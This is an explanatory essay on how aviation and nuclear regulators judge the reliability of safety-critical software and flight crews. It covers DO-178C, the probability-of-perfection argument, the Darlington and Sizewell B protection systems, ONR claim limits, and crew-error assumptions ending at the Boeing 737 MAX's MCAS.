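For hardware, this ban helps make the billion-hour target checkable. Suppose a catastrophe requires a main pump to fail while its backup is already broken without anyone knowing. If the backup is in that state a thousandth of the time and the main pump fails once per million hours, the two coincide once per billion hours. Engineers can estimate the first two figures from ordinary test and service data. They cannot multiply failure rates this way for two versions of a program, because the versions tend to fail together.

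### Development assurance under DO-178C

Engineers traditionally found design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly. The FAA still accepts this for simple systems. In the circular, it acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its possible states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The manufacturer may then rely on development assurance, applied more rigorously where a malfunction would do more harm.

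For software, the FAA accepts DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011 as a light revision of DO-178B from 1992. The standard sets objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements, and largely leaves the choice of method to the developer. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, there are 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. Someone other than the developer must check 33 of them at level A and 21 at level B. Level A therefore adds only two objectives and twelve independent checks to level B, although its permitted probability of failure is a hundred times lower.

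At level A, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also meet a demanding test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program deploys the air brakes on the wings after landing only if the left wheels carry weight, the right wheels carry weight and the pilot has armed the system. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a single condition false, a different one each time.

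Testers write these tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code. Rushby points out that this exercises the code thoroughly, forces developers to write requirements as detailed as the code, and exposes code that no requirement calls for. DO-178B does not state these purposes, which makes it hard to judge a substitute for the test. A mathematical proof, for example, might replace the thorough testing but miss the unwanted code. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator's guidance, allows alternatives that ensure an equivalent level of software safety, but nobody has measured the level that the standard achieves.

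RTCA warns in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Safety analysts therefore cannot enter a failure rate for level A software in their calculations as they would for a pump. RTCA also declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because it had no confidence in the available methods. The warning is easy to overlook, and Rapita's table of the levels lists 10⁻⁹ next to level A.

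IEC 61508 allows a developer who has followed the prescribed methods to claim that the whole safety function meets its target. The FAA is more candid about what its figures cover. It applies them only to "statistically controllable" causes of failure, so a calculated failure probability of one in a billion describes the hardware and in effect assumes that the software contains no dangerous mistake. This leaves a gap that Rushby calls a conundrum. Regulators want failures to be rarer at higher assurance levels, and the aviation software standard requires more evidence of correctness at those levels, but it does not explain why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer.

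### Hazards outside the numerical rule

The FAA has also made several exceptions, listed in the current text of section 25.1309. The circular and the rule that introduced this text, FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), explain most of them.

One exception covers escape slides and emergency lighting. A slide that fails to inflate is dangerous only if people have to leave in a hurry, and the danger then depends on where the fire is, how the airplane has come to rest and which other exits work. The FAA concluded that nobody could determine the probabilities of so many different evacuations. It also failed to define scenarios in which a manufacturer could demonstrate compliance. It requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

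Section 25.810 requires five consecutive slide deployments at each exit without a failure. If one fails, the manufacturer must correct the cause and repeat all five. Section 25.812 requires, among other things, that the lighting have enough power to last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. These tests will expose a bad design, but they provide little evidence of reliability. Under the formula for failure-free testing, five successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that a slide fails less than 45% of the time.

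If a spinning engine rotor disc bursts and its fragments escape the engine casing, they can cut through fuel tanks, control lines or the cabin. Because this single failure can destroy an airplane, a manufacturer could hardly satisfy the ban on such failures. Section 25.903 instead requires design precautions to minimise the hazard to the airplane, for example by routing hydraulic lines so that one fragment is unlikely to cut them all. A separate set of regulations, part 33, covers the engine itself. The FAA sees no need to assess the same event again under section 25.1309. The weakness is that "minimise" has no clear end point, so the regulator has to decide when the manufacturer has done enough.

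For two other hazards, the FAA limits the consequences of a failure instead of its probability:

- **Jammed flight controls.** The FAA considers it impractical to calculate how often a control surface will jam. The manufacturer must assume that it does, in any position it normally reaches and in almost any phase of flight, and show that the airplane can still land safely. The chance of further failures that would prevent a safe landing must be no more than one in a thousand.
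- **Brakes.** A single failure may at most double the distance the airplane needs to stop. The FAA then has no need to know how often brakes fail or on what kind of runway.

These seem to be the most convincing exceptions, because a test pilot or an engineer with a simulator can check whether the airplane meets their conditions. They work only where designers can make the failure survivable.

The FAA keeps the exceptions narrow. If a broken hydraulic line weakens the brakes and also disables the panels that reduce lift after landing, the effect on the panels still falls under the numerical rule. The FAA also rejected Pratt & Whitney's request to exempt more engine parts. Regulators do not always agree on the exceptions. EASA, for example, exempts jammed controls from the ban on single failures but not from the probability limits.

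Regulators have also made the opposite change for thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's exhaust forwards to slow the airplane on the runway. Manufacturers used to have to show that the airplane would remain controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. Since 2024, they may instead show that such a deployment is extremely improbable, an option the FAA had already allowed case by case. One consulting firm objected, citing what it said were three deployments in the previous twelve months. The FAA replied that these were component failures or false warnings and that no reverser had deployed.

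### The probability of perfection

Rushby answers the conundrum with an idea that Bertolino and Strigini, and separately Littlewood, had proposed more than a decade earlier. An assessor estimates the probability that a program is perfect, rather than how often it fails. Perfect here means that the program will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Good development methods can reasonably make an assessor more confident that a program contains no dangerous mistake, even though they cannot show that it fails at most once per billion hours. Level A software should then be more likely to be perfect than level B software.

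Since perfect software never fails, all of the risk comes from the possibility that the program is imperfect:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

Suppose a protection system may fail on at most one demand in a thousand. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing alone would take about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the assessor accepts a 10% chance that the program is imperfect, the tests only have to show that an imperfect version would fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred. That takes about 460 demands without a failure.

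Failure-free service strengthens the argument, because a faulty program would probably have failed by now. If *c* is the initial confidence that the program is perfect, and a faulty version would fail at a rate *λ*, then Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is imperfect after *t* hours without failure:

$$P(\text{imperfect} \mid t) = \frac{(1-c)\,e^{-\lambda t}}{c + (1-c)\,e^{-\lambda t}}$$

An assessor might be 90% confident that a new program has no faults and think that a faulty version would fail once per million hours. After three million hours without failure, the chance that the program is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.55%. Multiplying this by one failure per million hours gives an expected rate of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Without the initial confidence, the same record would support a claim of only about one failure per million hours.

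The difference is even greater over the life of a fleet. If the airplanes will fly another 100 million hours, this assessor puts the chance of any failure at about half a percent. An assessor who starts by regarding every failure rate as equally likely, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, puts it at 97%. A regulator who wants no airplane of a type ever to have such a failure therefore needs some initial belief that the program is perfect, because no realistic amount of testing can provide that belief.

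The obvious objection is that the 90% is a judgement. If a faulty version would fail only once per 100 million hours, the chance that the program is imperfect stays near 10% even after three million hours of service without failure. The assessor can guard against a wrong guess about *λ*, the failure rate of a faulty version, by taking the worst possible value, which gives an expected failure rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The assessor has no similar protection against a wrong guess about *c*, the initial confidence that the program is perfect. Starting from 50% instead of 90% makes the worst case about seven times higher, and the assessor cannot tell from three million hours of flying which starting figure was right.

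Such a judgement may be easier to defend for a very simple program. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* describes a result by Littlewood and Rushby for a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is complex and has a measured failure probability, while channel B does only the essential work and is simple enough that it may be perfect. The system's failure probability is at most A's failure probability multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

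Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs in this way would be unsafe, because a difficult input may make both fail. But B is either perfect or not, regardless of the demand, so A's failure on a particular demand does not affect whether B is perfect. The expert's two estimates can still be linked, because learning that A is worse than expected may also lower the expert's confidence in the team that built B. Burns and Littlewood argue that this problem disappears for missed deadlines if engineers measure A's timing and establish B's by analysis, but they have to assume that the deadlines themselves are right.

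That assumption points to a more general weakness in DO-178C, which addresses whether a program meets its written requirements. A program can meet them and still be dangerous. To be perfect, it would have to meet the requirements that should have been written.

### What the service record supports

Rushby found no crash in passenger service that investigators had attributed to a software error. About a decade later, Daniels and Tudor made the narrower claim that, in nearly 30 years, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly.

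The qualification about requirements matters because Daniels and Tudor list several accidents in which the software did what its developers had specified. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. The requirements allowed the wing panels and thrust reversers to deploy only when both main wheel struts registered the airplane's weight, which delayed their deployment. At São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran the runway after the pilot pulled back only one of the two thrust levers because the other engine's reverser was out of order. The requirements did not allow for that combination. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in the same group. MC/DC testing would not have prevented the Warsaw accident, because testers derive the expected result from the same requirements.

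The service record can do little to show that a program meets the billion-hour target, because that would require three billion failure-free hours. Boeing counted 27,012 commercial jets in service in 2021. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, the world fleet accumulates about 81 million hours a year. Collecting three billion hours would take about 37 years even if every jet ran the same program, but each type runs different programs and the manufacturers keep changing them.

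The record provides more evidence about the total risk. British regulators originally allowed one severe accident per ten million hours from all of an airplane's systems together. Checking that figure takes 30 million flight hours, which the world fleet flies in under five months. Coding mistakes have caused far fewer crashes than that limit allows. Even the accidents that Daniels and Tudor attribute to bad requirements are few for so many hours, although an average over the whole fleet can hide a dangerous new type of airplane.

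Crashes are also a crude measure, because pilots and other systems often prevent a software failure from causing a crash. Rushby points to an accident with serious injuries and to several incidents involving software that had flown far less than a billion hours. He suggests that recent software may fail about once per ten million hours, or more often. He thinks extensive testing of complete airplanes could keep the failure probability of imperfect software to about one in a thousand. On these figures, level A development leaves about one chance in 10,000 that a program is imperfect. This would be an impressive result, though far from one in a billion, and Rushby offers it only as plausible.

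It is also unclear how much credit the standard deserves. Rushby lists other possible causes, including thorough accident investigation, slow changes in design, close supervision by Boeing and Airbus, and a small number of suppliers with long experience. He worried that outsourcing to firms without this background would weaken the safeguards even if those firms met every objective. Engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturers do much of the daily oversight. This arrangement gives them detailed knowledge of the product but also a conflict of interest. Companies rarely publish their internal data, so outsiders cannot separate these effects.

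Daniels and Tudor propose improving the method with more mathematical proof. They cite a 2018 trial on automotive software in which three methods each found all 48 errors the organisers had planted. A proof-based tool from Tudor's own company also found a 49th, and took 60 to 80% less time. Faster checking is useful, but the airline record suggests that better requirements are needed more. Daniels and Tudor argue that formal languages can also improve requirements, by making them unambiguous and exposing contradictions. A consistent requirement could still be unsafe in a situation nobody foresaw, as at Warsaw.

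EASA has been less willing than Daniels and Tudor to rely on the record. At a meeting that one of them attended, EASA officials said they would not accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against a mistake that could disable all of an airplane's flight controls. EASA favours an additional safeguard, such as dissimilar software written by separate teams. Daniels and Tudor reply that this position rests on a draft that EASA never formally issued and on research that does not clearly support it. They also argue that separate teams would inherit any faults in the shared requirements. This last objection is strong against a second version of the same program, but weaker against a simple backup with its own requirements.

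## Nuclear protection computers: a limit on what may be claimed

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as pressure and neutron levels, and shuts the reactor down when one of them crosses a limit. It may go for months without having to act, so engineers express its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. Earlier systems used hard-wired equipment to decide when to shut down. In the 1980s, engineers in Canada and Britain designed power stations that would use computers instead, and regulators had to judge software whose failure rate nobody knew how to measure. Both countries' regulators accepted substitute evidence. The British regulator also set a claim limit, which capped the reliability that could be claimed for the computer system, and asked for a backup that did not use a computer.

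### Darlington: inspecting software that already existed

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that also absorbs neutrons. Each system has three channels and acts when two of them agree. Each system may be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. The utility, Ontario Hydro, and the designer, the state-owned company AECL, put the whole shutdown decision into software, using different computers and programming languages for the two systems. According to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, who interviewed the participants in 1992, Ontario Hydro expected to save a million Canadian dollars.

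The Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), then Canada's nuclear regulator, had no objection in principle in 1982. Its staff later found that the developers had departed from their own plan and had begun coding before issuing the specification. By 1987, the AECB could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements. *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, by Asmis, who had run the AECB division that approved such software, describes the regulator's problem. The AECB knew which accidents the shutdown systems had to handle, but it did not know how the software might fail, how often it would fail, or how to measure its reliability. It also could not extrapolate from a few tests, as engineers do when they expect a reactor's containment building that has survived one pressure to hold at every lower pressure.

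The AECB hired David Parnas, a software researcher, who recommended that the developers restructure and rewrite the code. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused, arguing that the code had a good history, that nobody had found a safety problem in it, and that a rewrite could introduce new mistakes. But experts in the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the AECB that there might be a serious problem. In November 1988, Ontario Hydro's internal review found that the software did not meet its original design standards. In January 1989, with the two sides deadlocked, Parnas proposed a mathematical inspection of the existing code.

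The programs were small. Craigen and colleagues list 7,000 lines of Fortran, 13,000 of Pascal and 6,000 of assembler, although published counts differ. When they asked for a count without comments, they learned that the rod system had about 2,550 executable lines.

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how the inspection worked. One team rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. Another team worked from the code and wrote a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. A third, independent team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference. The engineers then presented the results to the AECB at a formal walkthrough.

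Suppose the system must shut the reactor down if the pressure is above a limit, keep its previous decision if the pressure is just below the limit, and otherwise do nothing. The code might take a dozen intermediate steps to reach this decision, but the table has only three rows. If the code shuts the reactor down at the limit itself but the requirement mentions only pressures above it, the difference is easy to see, and someone has to decide whether it matters.

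The teams did almost all of this by hand. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* describes a subprogram with 34 executable lines that needed about 21 pages of tables. Kelly, who worked on the inspection, recalls 60- to 70-hour weeks for a year. The full documentation filled 25 three-inch binders for each shutdown system, and the walkthroughs took about 35 person-years. The inspection began in August 1989, and the AECB allowed the station to run at full power in February 1990.

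### What the inspection achieved

The participants disagreed about what they had gained. Parnas said the inspection had exposed a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and that an ambiguous document had caused it. The AECL engineer in charge of the requirements tables recalled no major discrepancies and thought the proofs had mainly served to convince the AECB. Kelly concluded that the utility had spent more than $30 million "with no increase in safety".

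Craigen and colleagues give a much lower cost for the verification, about a quarter of the $16 million (Canadian) spent on the shutdown computers. The delay lasted at least two or three months and perhaps as long as a year. Each month cost Ontario Hydro $20 million in interest, so the delay cost between $40 million and $240 million, against an expected saving of $1 million. Some of the delay may have had other causes, since Parnas noted that vibration and faulty bearings also held up the station.

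Kelly's verdict on safety relies partly on hindsight, because the AECB had no good way to tell whether the program was sound until the inspection gave it grounds for an opinion. His other criticism, that the inspection ignored the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine code), is harder to answer. Asmis confirms that the AECB considered such tools reliable because of their service record and checked them only through testing.

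The AECB's approval was also temporary. In a letter of February 1990, the AECB called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. The first licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software, because any change might have required the engineers to repeat the whole inspection. The AECB believed that the software was safe to run in the short term, so the approval differed from a waiver, though it resembled one. It objected that nobody could maintain the software without losing the evidence for its safety.

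For the redesign, the engineers listed the changes they considered likely and confined each to its own module. They checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, so each comparison was smaller than the original one. The regulator chose one slice of the finished product and examined it closely. Because the developers could not predict which slice, they had to do all of the work properly. Wassyng and two colleagues consider this much more effective than the original inspection, though all three work at a university centre for software certification, and Wassyng took part in that inspection.

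By 1989 Ontario Hydro had little choice but to keep the software, because the station was nearly ready and special hardware for a hard-wired replacement would have taken a year to obtain. Craigen and colleagues believe that the utility and AECL would otherwise have abandoned the software. The AECB was also under pressure, because it had agreed to the idea of using software in 1982 without settling what evidence it would require.

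### Sizewell B: a computer with a simpler system beside it

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, is Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor. Its main shutdown system, the primary protection system, uses computers, and its designers also included a secondary system that uses analogue circuits instead. *Fallstudie*, a university lecture on the station (Ulbrich, 2024), describes the primary system as four separate sets of sensors and computers that vote on whether to shut down the reactor.

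In June 1989, a minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The computer-based primary system therefore has no equivalent backup for the rarest faults. This can be reasonable, because less reliable protection can be enough for rarer faults. If protection fails once in 1,000 demands, a fault that occurs every 10,000 years causes an accident about once in ten million years, while a fault that occurs every year causes one about once in 1,000 years.

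The primary system's software had about 100,000 lines, roughly four times the combined total usually given for Darlington. In October 1991, three years into construction, the government said that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, would not consent to the system's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. Such a document explains, step by step, why people can rely on a system in a particular place and for a particular purpose, and gives the evidence for each step. Hansard records that the inspectorate wanted excellent production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing.

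Four organisations carried out five checks:

- NNC, an engineering company, reviewed the specifications, the source code and other development documents.
- Nuclear Electric checked that the design reflected the system's requirements.
- TA Consultancy Services compared each procedure in the code with its specification, using a mathematical analysis tool called MALPAS.
- Nuclear Electric compared the source code with the machine code installed in the computers.
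- Rolls-Royce and Associates ran about 55,000 randomly generated test cases.

Ulbrich puts the work at 250 person-years, about seven times the figure for the Darlington walkthroughs. The supplier, Westinghouse, had already spent about as much effort on its own checks.

The comparison with the machine code revealed 11 mismatches, one caused by a serious compiler defect. According to Ulbrich, these results leaked and were never officially published, so they deserve some caution. Even a perfect proof about the source code is of limited use if the reactor runs machine code that doesn't match it, so the results, if correct, support Kelly's complaint about Darlington, where nobody made this comparison.

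Passing all 55,000 tests would support a failure probability of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence, if the tests represented real use. According to Ulbrich, this was the target for the whole primary system. But guidance from today's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives typical figures of one in 1,000 for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary. Ulbrich's figure is probably a design target, and ONR's a more cautious final claim. On ONR's figures, the simple circuits were credited with a failure probability ten times lower than that of the computers, although the computers had undergone 250 person-years of checks.

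The modest claim surprised few specialists. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reported the conclusions of an official study group set up in 1995. The group advised that safety cases should not depend on software reliability beyond the "quite modest" levels that engineers can demonstrate. It also found that recent British work had been very expensive relative to the level of integrity finally accepted.

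Sizewell B began generating in February 1995, and ONR (2025) has been reviewing the case for running it until 2035. The plant's years of service provide little evidence about the software's reliability. If the protection system has had to act once a year, it has faced about 31 demands. Even a perfect record would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than one demand in ten.

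### The current British rules

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (NS-TAST-GD-046, issue 7, 2023) retains the demands the inspectorate made at Sizewell B. ONR scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026. The guide requires two kinds of evidence about software, and strong evidence of one kind cannot make up for unsound evidence of the other.

Production excellence means that the developers worked well from the first specification to the installed system. They should follow accepted standards, run a modern quality management system, and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it before installation. Others, who also did not manufacture it, should devise the test that shows it working with the plant. If ONR's inspectors find a weakness in the process, the operator has to compensate for it, for example with extra analysis of the source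 code.

In independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product. The team should preferably use different methods from the developers. For example, if the developers used one analysis tool to compensate for a weakness, the team might use another. If the team finds many faults, the operator must correct them, search the production process for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is sound.

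ONR sorts systems into three classes by their importance to safety and gives each an initial claim and a ceiling that applies even when the evidence is good. The SIL column shows which of the IEC 61508 methods ONR initially expects.

| Safety class | Expected methods | Initial failure probability claimed | Lowest that may be claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
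| 3 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR gives the SIL 4 methods a tenth of the credit that IEC 61508 does, and it expects the operator to support even that reduced claim with independent checks. It also highly recommends statistical testing.

ONR also limits how much credit operators can accumulate through many small claims. Suppose a plant has four minor computer systems, each of which might prevent half of the accidents that reach it. Multiplying their failure probabilities would appear to show that they cut the risk by a factor of 16. ONR says the combined claim for such systems in one accident sequence should be no better than about one failure in ten, because their software may fail together.

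ONR presents the limit of one in 10,000 as the best that anyone can justify with current techniques, and accepts that better techniques could lower it. The exact number looks like a convention. ONR does not derive it from a formula, and the 1998 study group referred to one in 10,000 in one place and, in another, to one in 100,000 for redundant channels running identical software.

There is still a good argument for having some ceiling. Suppose testers estimate that a program fails once in a million demands, but there is a 1% chance that they misunderstood how the plant behaves and the true figure is one in 100. The overall failure probability is then about one in 10,000. A further million tests based on the same misunderstanding would not lower that figure. A claim limit allows for mistakes in the argument, which ordinary confidence levels leave out.

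The drawback is that once a developer has reached one in 10,000, improving the program further does not strengthen the safety case. Any remaining risk reduction has to come from other equipment, which is usually possible at a nuclear plant because another device can shut the reactor down.

### What a backup of another technology adds

For the most critical functions, if a computer-based system has any separate backups, ONR expects at least one of them to work without a computer. ONR normally expects that backup to be simple hardware if the required failure probability is below one in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material.

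Suppose the computer fails on one demand in 10,000 and the backup on one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in ten million:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

Now suppose that 1% of the computer's failures also defeat the backup, perhaps because both systems rely on the same mistaken calculation of a safe pressure. The combined probability becomes

$$10^{-4} \times \left(0.01 + 0.99 \times 10^{-3}\right) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

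This is about one in 900,000, or eleven times worse. With the Sizewell B figures, the same 1% would make the result about a hundred times worse, because the computer is the less reliable of the two and the shared failures are therefore 1% of a larger number.

Testing cannot easily rule out such a small overlap. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the computer's failures also defeat the backup, engineers would have to observe about 300 computer failures without one joint failure. If the computer fails once per 10,000 demands, that takes about three million demands. To show that both systems fail together less than once in ten million demands, they would need to show an overlap below 0.1%, which takes about 30 million demands. Testing the combined system directly would take the same number, so the backup does not reduce the testing needed to show this failure rate.

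The case for independence must therefore rest on the design. A program and an analogue circuit have no compiler or code in common, and a very simple circuit may contain no design mistakes. The 1998 study group considered a claim of no design mistakes plausible only for extremely simple systems. It called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they relied on complete independence between two different software systems. ONR still considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent.

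This makes the simple backup the strongest part of the Sizewell B case, although it can still fail if it was designed around the same wrong assumption about the reactor as the main system. At Darlington, both shutdown systems used software, so the regulator's trust depended more on the inspection and on the differences between the two computers.

### Paragraph 191: deciding without reliability data

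When reliability data is unavailable, paragraph 191 of ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* calls for a case-by-case analysis with four elements. ONR applies this general instruction to computer-based safety systems as a class, and also to operators who want two different computer systems to provide protection that would normally need a hardware backup.

The analysis should examine all relevant scientific and technical issues. For a pair of computers, these include how each might fail and what could disable both. ONR also looks for differences in the equipment and in how each system detects a fault. For example, if one monitors pressure and the other temperature, the same unusual reading is less likely to make both respond wrongly.

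The operator should also review precedents from comparable cases. The Sizewell B inspectors had met regulators from the United States, Canada and France, according to Hansard (1992). Precedents are least helpful when a technology is new, as it was at Darlington, where the AECB assessed a software-based shutdown system for the first time. An old approval may also reflect methods that inspectors would no longer accept, and ONR warns that its expectations of particular techniques may change.

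If an item is complex, an independent third party should assess the case. ONR distinguishes this assessment from independent confidence-building because the third party checks the analyst's work. Richard Taylor, a consultant to the AECB, did something similar at Darlington, where he wrote many of the proofs himself and questioned Ontario Hydro when his results differed.

Finally, the operator should periodically review new technical information, precedents and good practice, because the original argument may weaken even if the equipment has not changed. For example, an operator who had assumed that separately written programs fail independently would have had to reconsider after Knight and Leveson's experiment.

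Paragraph 191 sets no pass mark, so it can be applied to technologies its drafters never considered, but two inspectors could follow all four steps and reach opposite conclusions. Using it with a claim limit is safer, because the limit restricts how much a plant depends on either inspector's judgement. When an operator proposes two computers, each must still meet the ordinary rules on production and independent checking.

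### Software in nuclear risk models

Operators also need a reliability figure for software in probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates the risk from the whole plant by combining the likelihood of faults with the failure probabilities of equipment. In 2022, ONR commissioned a consortium of German and British safety analysts to review this practice (ONR-RRR-112). They examined 52 documents and held workshops with industry and with ONR's inspectors. They concluded that no single method could estimate software reliability accurately, and that analysts might have to combine two or more. Other high-risk industries generally had nothing more advanced, and only the space industry took a comparable approach.

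The review found two main gaps in the guidance, one of which concerns best estimates. Analysts usually enter a best estimate for a pump or valve but a deliberately cautious figure for software. If a program passes 46,000 tests, the cautious figure, at 99% confidence, is one failure in 10,000 demands. The figure at 50% confidence, which ONR treats as a best estimate, is about one in 66,000. Entering the cautious figure alongside a pump's best estimate therefore makes the software look nearly seven times less reliable than its own best estimate would. ONR may accept a best estimate below one in 10,000 in the risk model, but the stricter limit still applies when its inspectors assess the computer itself.

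The other gap concerns failures that affect several channels. Analysts often assume that any software failure disables every channel running the same program. This is correct if all the channels receive the input that triggers the fault. But if the channels run on separate clocks, an error that depends on exact timing might disable only one. The review asked for guidance on when analysts could make less pessimistic assumptions.

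Overstating how likely software is to fail can direct money away from fixing a weak pump, just as Ashmore's implausibly low figures directed it away from the software. But a best estimate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and many programs have none. The review also recommended sensitivity studies, in which analysts change an uncertain figure and recalculate the risk. If a tenfold rise in the software's failure probability barely changes the plant's total risk, the operator has less need for an exact figure, but if the total rises sharply, the plant depends too heavily on a number that nobody can confirm.

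### The American alternative

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has relied less on a numerical ceiling. Under its 1993 policy, adopted in response to the staff paper SECY-93-087, applicants assume that a common-cause failure disables the digital protection system and work out what would happen in each accident the plant must withstand. If the failure could disable a safety function, they must provide a different means of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. This backup need not be an automatic system of the same grade, and operators may be able to act by hand if they have enough time. The policy also calls for separate displays and controls in the main control room.

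This resembles the FAA's rule for jammed flight controls, which also requires designers to make the failure survivable. The British approach gives credit, up to a limit, for evidence about the computer, whereas the 1993 American policy focused on what protection remains when the computer fails.

In May 2023, the NRC's commissioners expanded the policy in their decision on SECY-22-0076. Applicants may now use a risk-informed approach to argue that a particular common-cause failure contributes so little to the plant's risk that they do not need a different means of protection against it. This can spare them expensive equipment that adds almost no safety. But if the argument relies on the software rarely failing, the applicant must estimate the probability of failure, which the 1993 policy did not require. An applicant can avoid making this estimate by assuming that the software does fail and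 showing that the plant's total risk remains low.

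## Human operators: assumed to act correctly, or given an estimated error rate

An American nuclear plant may rely on its operators when a protection computer fails, and an airliner depends on its crew. A safety analyst then needs to know how often people will fail to do what the situation requires, but nobody can measure this failure rate the way they would measure a valve's. Nuclear analysts estimate the rate, while aviation regulators leave it out and, under certain conditions, let the manufacturer assume that the crew acts correctly.

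### The assumption of correct crew action

In its 2024 circular, the FAA says that quantitative assessments of crew error are not currently feasible. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to deal with a failure therefore does not include a probability of crew error in its analysis. Instead, it must verify that the airplane gives the warning in all relevant conditions, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the necessary action in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume the crew completes the action. Otherwise, it must change the task or the system.

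Facts about the crew's working conditions serve as substitute evidence in place of an error rate. Some of this evidence comes from design rules. Warnings must be easy to notice and understand, even when several appear at once, and an urgent one must come early enough for the crew to prevent a catastrophe. Switches that would be dangerous to press by mistake may need guards. The crew's response must not require exceptional skill or strength. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, review each task. In complicated cases, they may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight. The rest of the evidence comes from training. For example, FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required airlines to train pilots in manual flying and in recovery from stalls.

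Everyday flying gives some support to the assumption that operators act correctly. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the FAA, cites observations in which malfunctions threatened control of the flight path on 20% of normal flights. Accidents are so rare that crews must be handling nearly all of these malfunctions successfully.

But the assumption also affects how seriously the manufacturer treats a failure. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and would destroy the airplane unless the crew intervened. If the crew always succeeds, the effect may be only "major", and a rate of one in 100,000 hours is acceptable. If crews fail one time in ten, the true rate of catastrophe is

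$$10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6} \text{ per flight hour}$$

which is a thousand times the permitted rate. To stay within the limit, crews could fail only once in 10,000 attempts. Showing that at 95% confidence would take 30,000 trials without a failure, each with a crew that did not expect the fault.

The available data do not suggest that crews are this reliable with every fault. A study by Roelen and Wever of 476 accidents between 1990 and 2000, described by Chandra and colleagues, found that crews responded inappropriately in 25% of cases in the oldest aircraft and 4% in the newest. These figures are not error rates, because crews that handle a fault successfully seldom appear in accident records. In a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, Perez Gago examined investigation reports from 2000 to 2024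 and also found better responses in newer aircraft. However, crews still responded poorly to failures of instruments, fuel systems and automatic flight systems, and alert messages did little to help. Because responses vary with the aircraft and the fault, a single error rate for crews would mean very little.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the plane's nose up when it was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

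Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and rated the result "major". NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions behind this assessment:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure.
- Doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength.
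- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, for example by re-trimming (resetting the stabiliser).
- Pilots would follow the procedures they had memorised.

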